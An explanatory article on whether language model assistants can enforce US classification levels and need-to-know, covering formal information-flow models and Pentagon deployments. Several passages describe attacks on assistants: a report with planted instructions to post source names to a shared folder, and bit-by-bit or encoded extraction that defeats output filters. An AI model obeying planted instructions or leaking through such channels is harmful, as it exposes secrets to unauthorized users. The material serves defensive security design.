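# Can language model assistants enforce classification levels and need-to-know boundaries?

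## What the rules demand and how an assistant handles information

Governments restrict access to secrets in two ways. They classify information by the harm its disclosure would do, and they require even a person cleared for that level to need the particular item, a rule known as need-to-know. A language model assistant answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It combines a language model, which produces text, with software that searches documents, stores notes, operates other programs and shows the user the result. US defense and intelligence agencies now run such assistants on restricted material. An assistant that serves many people may have access to more information than any one of them is allowed to see, so something has to keep information out of its answers to users who aren't allowed to see it.

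Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now heads the software company Unstructured, described a typical case in German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), an article in *Fortune*. An analyst who works on Iraq asks an assistant to list the real names of the agency's human sources in some part of Asia. Even if the analyst holds a TOP SECRET clearance and the names are classified TOP SECRET, the assistant should not answer. Raymond says an Iraq analyst has "no business" reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, let alone learning who the sources are. A colleague with the same clearance but a different assignment might properly receive the whole list.

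### Levels, compartments and markings

A classification level ranks information by the damage to national security that its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The US has three levels, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) defines in its manual of markings: CONFIDENTIAL for damage, SECRET for serious damage, and TOP SECRET for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. UNCLASSIFIED is a marking but not a level. Under Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), a person eligible for a higher level of clearance is also eligible for the lower ones.

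Within a level, agencies restrict particular subjects to compartments, and a person needs a separate admission, called a read-in, to enter each one. Reporting from human sources falls under the HUMINT Control System (HCS). ClearanceJobs' *How Is Sensitive Compartmented Information SCI Marked* (2020) gives the sample banner line TOP SECRET//HCS//NOFORN, which lists the level, the control system and a limit on distribution. The ODNI manual also requires the compartment, so a real document would carry HCS-O ("operations") or HCS-P ("product"). Special access programs work on the same principle. Officials may create one only if the information faces a specific, exceptional threat and the normal criteria for its level do not protect it well enough, or if a statute requires the program.

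Dissemination markings then narrow the readership further, by nationality, by employer or even by name. The requirements below come from the ODNI manual.

| Marking | What it requires of a reader |
|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | A TOP SECRET clearance |
| HCS-P | A read-in to the HCS "product" compartment |
| NOFORN | US affiliation, and a post with or for a federal, state, local, tribal or territorial government |
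| REL TO USA, GBR | Affiliation with the United States or the United Kingdom |
| ORCON | Affiliation with a department or agency that the originator of the information has specified |
| NODIS | US affiliation, and permission for that individual by name |
| IMCON | Nothing further; the marking does not affect access |

A computer can check most of these rows by comparing a user's recorded attributes with the marks on a document, and ODNI drew up the full list partly so that automated systems could do so. A few entries are harder to check this way. For one marking on proprietary information, the manual's only guidance is to contact the originator. Another, DISPLAY ONLY, lets the listed foreign readers view a document but not copy it, and ODNI wants automated systems to refuse them access wherever the system cannot prevent copying. An assistant that restates documents in its answers would seem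 to be such a system. Even when all the marks match, access to classified information still requires a need-to-know determination under the manual, and no marking in the table supplies one.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material below the classified levels, such as taxpayer or law enforcement records, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The test for access is looser than for classified information and doesn't involve a clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), agencies should share CUI when doing so furthers a lawful government purpose, complies with the law that protects the information, and doesn't violate another law or an authorized limit on dissemination. The rules also favor disclosure. Only the agency that designated the information may add such a limit,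 and an official who still has significant doubt about adding one after consulting the agency's policy should leave it off. An assistant tuned to withhold whenever in doubt would therefore misapply the CUI rules, even if the same habit worked well for source names.

### The conditions for access

Executive Order 13526 sets the conditions for classified information. In section 4.1(a) of the text published by the Information Security Oversight Office, the body within the National Archives that oversees classification, a person may have access provided that:

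1. an agency head or a designee has found the person eligible;
2. the person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement;
3. the person has a need to know the information.

The order dates from December 2009 and still governs. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office told agencies to follow it, including its access rules, when they put classified information on AI systems (*ISOO Notice 2026-01*, 2026). Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) still described classification as governed almost exclusively by executive order, with nuclear weapons information the main exception. The Defense Department's manual, in the edition kept by the Department of the Air Force (2025), repeats the order's conditions in nearly the same words.

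A personnel database can record a person's eligibility and signature, but need-to-know is a judgement. Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines it as a determination that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. It therefore concerns one person, one body of information and one task, and it can lapse when the task ends. The 1995 order assigns the judgement to an authorized holder of the information. It requires holders to verify the other person's eligibility, confirm the need, and challenge requests that do not look well founded. In practice, when an analyst requests a file, the colleague who has it asks why the analyst wants it. Order 13526 requires only a determination "within the executive branch", which seems to let an agency decide in advance, for instance by admitting a whole team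 to a document library. Most computer systems depend on such advance decisions.

Such a decision ends up as a list of permissions, and the list is an approximation. Agencies must update their routine distribution lists at least once a year, and recipients must report relevant changes in their status, but the list is wrong between a change and the next update. The Iraq analyst may have joined the Asia desk on Monday for a two-week loan and not yet be on its list, or may have left that desk in the spring and still be on it. Even a current list records only that the analyst may open the Asia reports, not whether today's question relates to the work that justified the permission. The rules also allow exceptions that no standing list would cover: temporary access to a higher level for up to 180 days, waivers of need-to-know for historians and former presidents, and emergency disclosure to people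 who are not eligible for access.

An assistant can also err by withholding too much. Order 13526 directs agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access, so refusing every request would not comply with it.

The three conditions apply to people, so none of them can apply to an assistant. Under the order, an assistant is part of an automated information system, and agencies must have procedures to ensure that such systems prevent access by unauthorized persons. The order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Read literally, an assistant fails this standard if a cleverly phrased request would get it to reveal the source names, even if it usually refuses, because every user has had the opportunity to learn them, whether or not anyone has tried.

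### How a secret gets into an answer

When a user sends a question, the software around the model assembles one text, called the context, from the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the question and any documents the software has fetched. The model continues that text a piece at a time. It may write an answer for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a database query. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and has the model continue. A document's markings enter the context as text, along with its words. A marking such as "(TS//HCS-P//NF)" may influence what the model writes next but cannot by itself prevent anything.

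A secret can reach the assistant's answer by four routes. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If an agency trains a model on its own reports, the right question may bring out facts from them, and the weights keep no usable record of which report a fact came from or how that report was marked. Every user also gets the same weights. German writes that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. "Any" is probably too strong, and how much comes out has to be measured. German also mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data. The possibility of leaks is enough to explain the criticism that report met.

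Information can also reach the model through its context. A user may paste in a document, or the software may search a store of documents and insert the passages it finds, a step called retrieval. German describes systems for government users in which the searchable library holds only documents that the analyst may read, and a commercial model on secure servers writes the answers. If the Iraq analyst asks about Asia, the assistant can't draw on reports the analyst may not read, provided that the library really excludes them and the model never trained on them.

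Stored memory is a third route. Many assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If an analyst worked on the Asia desk last year, the assistant's notes may still name a source months after the analyst's need to know ended. If a team shares one memory, the notes may come from someone else's conversation. Secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of each session, according to German. This closes the route, but it leaves the assistant with no record of earlier sessions.

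Finally, an assistant can receive information from tools. When it queries a personnel database, reads a mailbox or calls another program, it often uses its own account, which may have wider permissions than the user's. Because that account is authorized, the database returns the names even if the user isn't permitted to see them.

The model can use memory and tool results only after they enter its context, so strictly speaking it has only two sources, its weights and its context. The finer division is still useful because the material arrives at different times and under different people's authority. For example, a permission that was correct when a note was saved to memory may no longer be correct when the note is retrieved.

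### Where a check can stand

The earliest check can run before the model reads anything. Software compares the user's attributes with the markings on each document, note or tool result and leaves out anything the user is not authorized to see. The model cannot repeat a report it never received, so this check works regardless of how the model behaves. However, it requires correct markings and has no effect on information already in the model's weights.

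Developers can also put a check inside the model. They can train it to refuse certain requests, tell it in the context who the user is, or give different groups of users different weights. Separate weights keep a secret out of the models used by people who may not see it. Training and instructions leave the secret accessible to the model and rely on the model not to reveal it. With these two methods, the model can respond to the meaning of a request, including its stated purpose, which a permission list leaves out, but they make refusal only more likely, not certain.

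A filter, a second model or a human reviewer can check the model's draft before the user sees it. Restricted information can be hard to recognize, because a paraphrase of a secret carries no marking unless someone adds one, and facts that are harmless individually may be restricted in combination.

The last place for a check is before a tool acts. An assistant that can send email or write to a shared folder can disclose a secret without showing it to the user, so a check on the displayed answer would miss it. Software can hold each proposed action until it has compared the recipient with the origin of the data to be shared.

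These positions protect against different things. In the case of the Iraq analyst, if the source names are in a document store, a filter on retrieval is enough to keep them out of that conversation. If the names are in the model's weights, the filter can't block them, and the agency has to rely on the model refusing to give them or on someone catching them in the draft.

### Outside leaks, markings and the wrong colleague

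Public discussion of secrecy and AI tends to conflate several worries. The most familiar is that secrets will leave the government because a company will see what officials type, keep it, or train its next model on it. The Information Security Oversight Office's notice is largely about this danger. The usual remedy is to keep the assistant on an isolated and approved network, but this does not limit what users of that network learn from one another's files.

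An assistant may also mark its own output incorrectly. Under Order 13526, a person who paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document is performing derivative classification and must use markings consistent with those of the source. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings* prescribes standard formats. Agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, the last year for which Harper found government-wide figures, and assistants that summarize classified reports will presumably add many more. Carrying a source's marking forward is fairly mechanical. But when that marking is improper or incomplete, the Defense Department's manual reserves the classification decision for the government and bars contractors from making it, which suggests that an assistant should not make it either.

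An assistant could pass both of these tests, running on a sealed network and correctly labeling its answer TOP SECRET//HCS-P//NOFORN, and still give the Iraq analyst a list of sources in Asia. The main concern here is whether an assistant tells one cleared user what only another may know. A classified network's outer defenses do little to prevent such a disclosure, because both users are already inside them. Raymond expects that if every analyst's assistant had all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who now studies defense technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the opposite risk to German, that an assistant given too little information cannot do its job.

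## Formal models of classified information flow

An assistant on a classified network serves people with different permissions, as did the shared computers of the early 1970s, where many users ran programs at once and drew on one store of files. Bell and LaPadula (1973), working at the MITRE Corporation under an Air Force contract, defined security for such a machine in *Secure Computer Systems*. They defined a compromise as access to information by anyone who lacks either the clearance or the need-to-know. They wanted to certify that no compromise could happen inside the computer, and they insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy", a standard that an assistant would not have met by refusing unauthorized requests almost every time.

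### Labels, their order and the join

A security label in this model has two parts, a level and a set of compartments, for example (SECRET, {IRAQ}). Users and programs carry labels as well as files. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

(L₁, K₁) ≥ (L₂, K₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂

A user may read a file only if the user's label dominates the file's. Someone with a TOP SECRET clearance who has been admitted only to the IRAQ compartment may read a (SECRET, {IRAQ}) report but not a (CONFIDENTIAL, {CHINA}) one, even though CONFIDENTIAL is the lowest classified level. Labels are only partially ordered. For example, neither (TOP SECRET, {IRAQ}) nor (SECRET, {CHINA}) dominates the other, so no one can rank all users on a single scale of trust. Four levels (counting UNCLASSIFIED) and ten compartments give 4 × 2¹⁰,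 or 4,096, possible labels.

Bell and LaPadula called the compartments "needs-to-know categories" and gave project numbers as an example. Their model treats need-to-know as membership in a set, so a proof about the model has the same limits as agencies' permission lists.

Permissions also change while a system is running. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it raises a user's clearance, adds to a user's compartments or lowers a file's classification. They expected "severe questions" about the opposite changes, which can leave a file open to a user who is no longer allowed to read it. For example, an analyst who leaves the Asia desk may still have an Asia report open.

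Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 shifted attention from who may open a file to where information may travel. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that dominates both. For classified information, the join takes the higher level and all the compartments:

(L₁, K₁) ⊔ (L₂, K₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), K₁ ∪ K₂)

Suppose an assistant summarizes a (SECRET, {IRAQ}) report together with a (TOP SECRET, {CHINA}) report. The summary gets the label (TOP SECRET, {CHINA, IRAQ}). A TOP SECRET user admitted only to IRAQ may not read it, although that user could read the Iraq report. A SECRET user admitted to both compartments may not read it either. A summary can thus have fewer permitted readers than either source.

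The join is a safe label whatever the summary contains. But if the assistant used nothing from the China report, the label is higher than necessary, and the Iraq analyst cannot read a summary that could have been shared.

### No reading up, no writing down

By the mid-1970s the model had two rules, which Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated in modern notation:

- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
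- **No writing down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

The program's label here is the one its user has chosen to work at, which may be lower than the user's clearance. An analyst with a TOP SECRET clearance can work at SECRET to write a SECRET memo, but can't open TOP SECRET files in the same session. A program may add to a file with a higher label than its own if it doesn't read that file. It can both read and write a file only if their labels are exactly the same.

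The ban on reading up resembles the ordinary rule for paper documents. The ban on writing down exists because programs act with their users' permissions and may not do what those users intend. Bell and LaPadula noticed in 1973 that a program allowed to append to a file might add more highly classified material, which the file's readers would then see without breaking the reading rule. In their 1976 report, which Rushby quotes, Bell and LaPadula explained that the model protects "information containers rather than ... the information itself", so a malicious program could move a secret into a container with a lower label. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the 1973 work, extended the argument to accidents such as a bug or an unexpected side effect. The rule applies to both malice and accidents because it does not depend on why a program tries to write.

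This makes it well suited to an assistant that an outsider may trick. For example, a China analyst might ask an assistant to summarize a folder of (TOP SECRET, {CHINA}) reports, one of which contains planted instructions to post the names of sources in a folder open to the whole building. The model may well comply, but if software outside the model enforces the ban on writing down, the post will fail because the shared folder's label does not dominate the session's.

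Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem states that if a system starts in a secure state and every step preserves security, it never reaches an insecure state. Rushby thought this established very little. A similar theorem holds for any property that can be checked state by state, and McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, proved an essentially identical one for a model that lets information move only from higher labels to lower ones. Rushby also pointed out that the formal definition allows an ordinary program to lower a file's label. A system could relabel a TOP SECRET file as UNCLASSIFIED and then let everyone read it, while satisfying both rules at every moment. Bell and LaPadula's own procedure for changing labels did forbid this, a restriction Rushby called "utterly essential" to any real security.

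### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, at the research institute SRI, proposed a stricter test, under which nothing that more highly cleared users do may affect what less cleared users see afterwards. They defined security by what users see, without reference to files or permissions. The test became the formal basis for many military policies on computers that hold data at several classification levels.

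Formally, a machine receives a sequence α of actions, each consisting of a user and a command. Write out(α, v, c) for the output that user v gets from command c after that sequence. Write purge(α, v) for the same sequence after deleting every action by a user whose label v's label does not dominate. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence α, user v and command c,

out(α, v, c) = out(purge(α, v), v, c)

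An Iraq analyst on such a machine sees exactly what they would have seen if the China desk had never used it. The same is true for a China analyst and the Iraq desk's actions, so compartments need no special treatment.

For a program that runs once and stops, there is a simpler form. Take any two runs whose inputs differ only in what the observer may not see. The outputs that the observer can see must be the same in both. A textbook example, which appears in lecture notes from the University of Oregon, uses two variables, a SECRET x and a TOP SECRET y:

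```
if y = 0 then x := 1 else x := 0
```

The variable x ends as 1 if y is 0 and as 0 if y is 7, so anyone who reads x learns whether y is zero. The program therefore fails the test, even though no statement copies y into x. This is an implicit flow, in which information travels through the choice of branch. One run reveals a single bit, but a program can recover a 32-bit number by testing each binary digit in turn.

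A monitor that only observes which statements run can miss a leak. Suppose x starts at 0 and the program is only "if y = 0 then x := 1". When y is 7, nothing writes to x, so a monitor that updates labels only on writing leaves x marked SECRET. A reader who finds 0 there still learns that y isn't zero. A sound check has to account for the branch the program did not take. Dorothy and Peter Denning's 1977 paper, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described how to do this by analyzing a program before it runs. Their method can prove that results meant to be nonconfidential do not depend on confidential input, and they judged it simple enough to build into most existing compilers.

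Assistants also take actions that depend on conditions. If a user tells an assistant to email the Iraq desk only when the China report confirms a source, the email's arrival reveals the confirmation even if it contains only "Meeting at ten". Some security proofs for agents (assistants that use tools to carry out tasks) establish only explicit secrecy, which covers copied data but not this kind of leak. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) instead have the model write a complete plan, in a small language with visible branches, before any tool runs. Software can then check both the data that the plan copies and the conditions on which its actions depend. In an agent that chooses one step at a time, the branching happens inside the model, where there is no program text to analyze.

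### Covert channels and runs that never finish

A covert channel carries information through a part of a system not designed to carry it, such as a lock or a delay. Rushby describes one, discovered by P. S. Tasker of MITRE, in which every step obeys both of Bell and LaPadula's rules. A malicious program working at a high level reads a secret. It encodes the secret by opening some of a set of low-level files for reading, with open files standing for ones and closed files for zeros. It then closes the secret file and lowers its own level to that of the low-level files. Finally, it checks which files it still has open and writes that pattern into a low-level file. People with a low clearance can then read the secret.

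Many features of an assistant's replies can serve as such channels, including their timing, their length and, most obviously, whether they are refusals. If an assistant answers "I can't discuss that" only when its files contain a source in the city the user named, the user can infer from the refusal that the source exists. Noninterference would require the assistant to give the same reply whether or not there was a source.

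Any such guarantee depends on what its designers count as output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from security researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, says sensitive information should not leak "even via side-channels", meaning effects such as timing. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels that lie beneath the components their design has to trust. A proof that leaves out timing may be correct even though a user may still learn something by measuring how long the system takes.

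Many proofs also leave out whether a program finishes. Consider this one:

```
while y = 0 do nothing
x := 1
```

Every run that finishes leaves x at 1, so a definition that compares only finished runs accepts the program. But an observer who sees the program finish knows that y is not zero, and one who waits long enough without seeing it finish can guess that y is zero. Researchers call a definition that ignores this leak termination-insensitive. The leak may be only one bit, but it grows if the program produces output as it runs. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret number, reveals the whole number. Enforcement software can cause a similar leak if it halts an agent's task partway for a reason that depends on a secret, since the user can see that the task stopped.

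### Why every system needs exceptions

Strict noninterference would rule out much ordinary computing. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the correct one. An encryption program turns a secret into text that anyone may carry, although the text depends on the secret. A headquarters may need to rewrite a TOP SECRET report as a SECRET warning for a unit in the field. Each case requires downgrading, which means deliberately lowering a label according to rules.

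Bell's 1974 revision allowed this through "trustworthy" subjects, which are programs exempt from the ban on writing down. A program could be exempted only after someone had demonstrated that it would not compromise information in the way the ban prevents.

An exception to the flow rules can leak information even when the trusted program works as its designers intended. Rushby recounts a case from T. Taylor in which a trusted program copies material between two files at the same level. During the copying, another user raises the level of the source file and adds more sensitive material, which the program then copies into the lower-level second file. Rushby proposes that the system block any change to a file's label while the file is in use.

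A language model would make a poor trusted program by Bell's test, because nobody can demonstrate how it will behave on every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and calls securely authorizing exceptions a longstanding challenge. The decision to downgrade information is better left to a person or to a program small enough to analyze. For example, a fixed program might let through only "yes" or "no", which limits the content of each answer to one bit.

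### What label a model's answer needs

In a conventional program, an analyst can often show that one result depends on a certain input and not on another. No one can yet do this reliably for a language model, which computes each piece of its answer from its weights and the text in its context. A sentence that looks as if it came from the Iraq report may owe its wording, or its inclusion, to the China report beside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore concludes that, for now, one can only assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs combined. Written with the join, the rule is

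label(answer) = label(weights) ⊔ label(everything in the context)

The label of a model's weights is the join of the labels of all its training data. If an agency trains a model on one (TOP SECRET, {CHINA}) report, every answer needs at least that label, including an answer about the capital of France. A model trained only on public text adds nothing to an answer's label, so the documents in the context determine it.

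The rule is sound but often far too restrictive. As a conversation takes in more material, its label can only rise, a problem known as label creep. At the end point the position paper describes, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

The same paper suggests three ways to research more precise labels. Researchers might estimate how much information an output carries about each input. They might remove or alter an input and measure how the model's actions change. Or they might study the model's internal workings closely enough to build a simpler program that stands in for it, then track labels through that program. At present these methods would yield only estimates, and an input that has little measured effect on the model's actions in ordinary requests could still be extracted by a carefully chosen one.

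A cruder method does give certainty. The software can discard the answer and run the model again without the China report, which amounts to filtering what the model reads. The report can't have influenced the new answer unless it also influenced the weights, the notes or the rest of the conversation.

### Applying the rules to models, users and tools

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply the classical rules to language models. They first argued against the obvious alternative, a filter that checks a model's answers for forbidden meaning.

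Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit on filters that see only a model's answer. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and the filter does not know which codes the user can reverse. For any harmless-looking text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, and the filter can't distinguish the two. A filter that must block every disguised version of a forbidden text therefore has to block everything or nothing. The proof covers answers of limited length, which makes it relevant to real systems. However, it is a worst-case result that assumes the model can carry out any code the user asks for, which Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, would struggle to do perfectly. A filter that also sees the request might detect the instructions for the code.

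They extended the argument to a model that is allowed to give only two different replies. A user assigns 0 to one reply and 1 to the other, then asks in separate conversations for the first bit of a forbidden text, the second bit and so on. Each reply is permissible, but together they spell out the text. The leak works as it does in the two-variable program, with the model's choice of reply in place of the branch.

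They proposed controlling which parts of a system may communicate. Users and models are subjects, which can start actions. External programs are tools, and models also count as tools because one model can call another. Files are objects. Every subject, tool and object has a security level. A model has a single level, which serves as its clearance when it acts and its classification when something else calls it.

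Glukhov and colleagues wrote their definitions mainly for integrity, meaning protection against tampering, because they considered prompt injection the more practical concern. A subject may read only files at its own level or higher and write only to files at its own level or lower, which keeps untrusted text away from trusted components. Protecting classified information requires the reverse, with subjects reading only at their own level or lower and writing only at their own level or higher. Glukhov and colleagues wrote that others could easily adapt the framework to confidentiality, and gave the example of letting subjects prompt objects or tools only "at the same security level or higher". But they define prompting an object as requesting its data, so for files this rule would let subjects read above their own level.

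The framework also assumes that all levels form a single scale, so it can't represent compartments such as IRAQ and CHINA, neither of which outranks the other. Extending it to a partial order seems straightforward, since Bell and LaPadula's rules already use one. Its treatment of models is harder to fix. In the framework, many models start at the lowest level and take on the level of whoever first prompts them, which protects secrets only if the weights contain nothing above that level. The framework also assumes that tools don't confuse data with instructions, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that language models do, and their framework treats models as tools as well as subjects.

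Because the definitions are so restrictive, the framework allows exceptions for text that has passed a strict check. The recommended check replaces free text with one of a fixed list of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]", and can store the details separately. A designer can examine every template in advance, which is impossible with free text. But the choice of template still conveys information. With 16 templates, each message can carry up to four bits about whatever the model has read, even if every blank stays empty.

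## Separate installations for each classification level

It is hard to work out which label a language model's answer needs. The US government has mostly avoided the problem by giving each network its own copy of the model. On a SECRET network, staff treat whatever the assistant writes as possibly SECRET until someone reviews it. The assistant there cannot reveal a TOP SECRET report unless someone has put one on the network. This protection does not depend on how the model behaves, but it works only between networks. The Iraq analyst and the colleague on the Asia desk both hold TOP SECRET clearances and probably use the same network.

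### Installing a model on an accredited network

The Defense Department rates cloud computing environments by Impact Level. Impact Level 5 (IL5), which covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), is the highest rating for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). IL6 covers data up to SECRET. IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

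An environment needs accreditation before it can hold such data. Accreditation is an official's formal decision, made after a security review, that a system may handle information up to a stated level. The review covers the model, the servers, the user accounts and the connections to other systems. A former defense official who helped test models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, called the work "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and the security conditions that apply to each, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The process for ChatGPT ran from February to the end of August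 2026.

The installed model does not learn from use, because answering questions leaves its weights unchanged. An agency may copy a model trained only on public text to a network at any level, but if it then trains the copy on SECRET reports, it can no longer move that copy to a network below SECRET.

OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data on the platform will stay in the government environment and will not be used to train its "public or commercial models". That wording would still allow someone to train a government-only model on the data, and every user of that model could then query that data.

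An assistant with fixed weights can still draw on saved conversations, so some secure systems erase each session when it ends. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil keeps its chat histories. Its version of Grok also offers "persistent projects" and reusable playbooks that capture institutional knowledge, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. If one team reuses a playbook that another wrote, information could pass between people with different needs to know, even if nothing moves to another network.

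Saved history also makes a spill harder to clean up. A spill happens when someone puts information on a network not approved for it, for example by pasting a SECRET paragraph into an unclassified assistant. Staff may then have to find and remove the information from the chat history, project files, search indexes and backups. Separating the networks cannot prevent spills, because people can retype what they have read elsewhere.

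### Moving data between networks

Analysts on a TOP SECRET network also need newspapers, public databases and SECRET reports. Agencies bring these in through cross-domain systems, which are controlled connections between networks at different levels.

Moving data up to a more restricted network obeys the ban on writing down, because the destination's label dominates the source's. The connection may include a data diode, hardware that carries signals in only one direction. An attacker who takes over a machine on the upper network still cannot send anything back through the diode. Incoming files can still do harm, so the system scans them for malicious code, but the scan is not designed to catch an ordinary-looking sentence written to manipulate a language model.

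One-way connections rule out some things that people expect of an assistant. A live web search, for example, needs a downward transfer first, because the query has to leave the network. If an assistant on a TOP SECRET network searched the web for an engineer in Shanghai, whoever ran the search service could learn that someone on that network was interested in the engineer. An agency can instead copy large collections upward in advance and search the copies, but it will then store a great deal that nobody ever asks about.

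To transfer data to a lower classification level, agencies use a guard, a program that inspects each item and releases only what meets fixed rules. A guard can check a message consisting of a ship's position and a time quite thoroughly, since each field has a known format and range. It can verify much less about a paragraph written by a language model, because the marking may be wrong and the wording may depend on any document in the model's context. Glukhov and colleagues proved that a filter cannot rule out a message in a code it cannot decode, and this limit also applies to a guard that checks only the finished text.

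A prose summary therefore usually needs a human reviewer before it moves to a lower classification level. The reviewer can compare it with its sources, but assistants can produce summaries much faster than people can check them. The Pentagon is also piloting AI for managing classification, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

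### System high and multilevel operation

Networks differ in how much their users may see. A 1988 Defense Department directive, since replaced, distinguished four modes of operation by the authorization every user of a system had to have.

| Mode | Clearance for all the data | Admission to all the compartments | Need-to-know for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Every user | Every user | Every user |
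| System high | Every user | Every user | Some users |
| Partitioned | Every user | Some users | Some users |
| Multilevel | Some users | Some users | Some users |

SIPRNet, the Defense Department's SECRET network, is a standard example of system high mode. Everyone with an account has a SECRET clearance, but a supply officer in Germany has no need to read most of what a planner in Hawaii writes. JWICS, which carries TOP SECRET material, is closer to partitioned mode because its users do not all have access to the same compartments. On both networks, file permissions and separate applications have to keep users out of material they are not allowed to see.

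In a true multilevel system, people with different clearances use one machine, and its software keeps the levels apart. Bell and LaPadula had this kind of machine in mind. A multilevel assistant could serve a SECRET user and a TOP SECRET user from one installation, but trusted software outside the model would have to control what the assistant reads and writes in each conversation.

Separate networks avoid the need for such software. If two networks share no hardware and have no connection, nothing users do on the upper one can change what users of the lower one see. The pair therefore satisfies noninterference in that direction, and nobody has to analyze the model to show it. A cross-domain system weakens this argument because secrets can leave through its downward channel. Any shared equipment also weakens it.

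Agencies could in principle give each compartment its own installation, and this may be practical for a few very sensitive programs. It becomes impractical with many compartments, because an analyst who needs to combine material from two of them needs an installation that holds both. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations at a single level, and need-to-know divides people even more finely than compartments do.

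A prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield data system that is not a language model, lacked these inner divisions. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer wrote that any authorized user could reach all its applications and data regardless of clearance or operational need, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the assessment was part of a process that helped the Army find and mitigate vulnerabilities. An assistant connected to such a system would make the flaw easier to exploit, since a user could ask for a secret without knowing which file held it.

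### Deployments up to December 2026

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Starshield AI. All three run at IL5, so staff may use them for CUI but not for classified information. The platform replaced some earlier experiments, including NIPRGPT, which was also limited to unclassified information. NIPRGPT had reached about 700,000 people before it closed at the end of 2025, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance.

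Pentagon officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. On September 22, 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Jon Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within two days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI official. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so Mazol's total was probably out of date or the two officials counted differently.

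The platform could do less than commercial assistants, at least for some of its users. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that one official could not build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox, and complained that it had no API, the interface through which other programs call a model. Other accounts conflict with the remark about agents. The Pentagon had been training sailors to build agents in July, and a senior official had said in April that staff had already made 100,000 of them. "Agent" may mean something simpler in those accounts, or features may have varied between users. An assistant connected to inboxes could leak their contents, so adding such connections would increase the need for controls between users even if the network boundary stayed the same.

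Commercial models have also run on classified networks. German reports that Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the infrastructure to run Anthropic's Claude on them under a 2024 arrangement. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and supports battlefield command. SOAA reported that the Army's own assistant, CamoGPT, can process classified information on SIPRNet but cannot reach the web.

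On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight committed to helping deploy their products at both IL6 and IL7. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had not finished their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no date for the models' arrival. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, described plans to extend GenAI.mil itself to both levels. In September, Mazol described the move to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs as still to come, and by early December the department had not publicly announced that the extension was complete.

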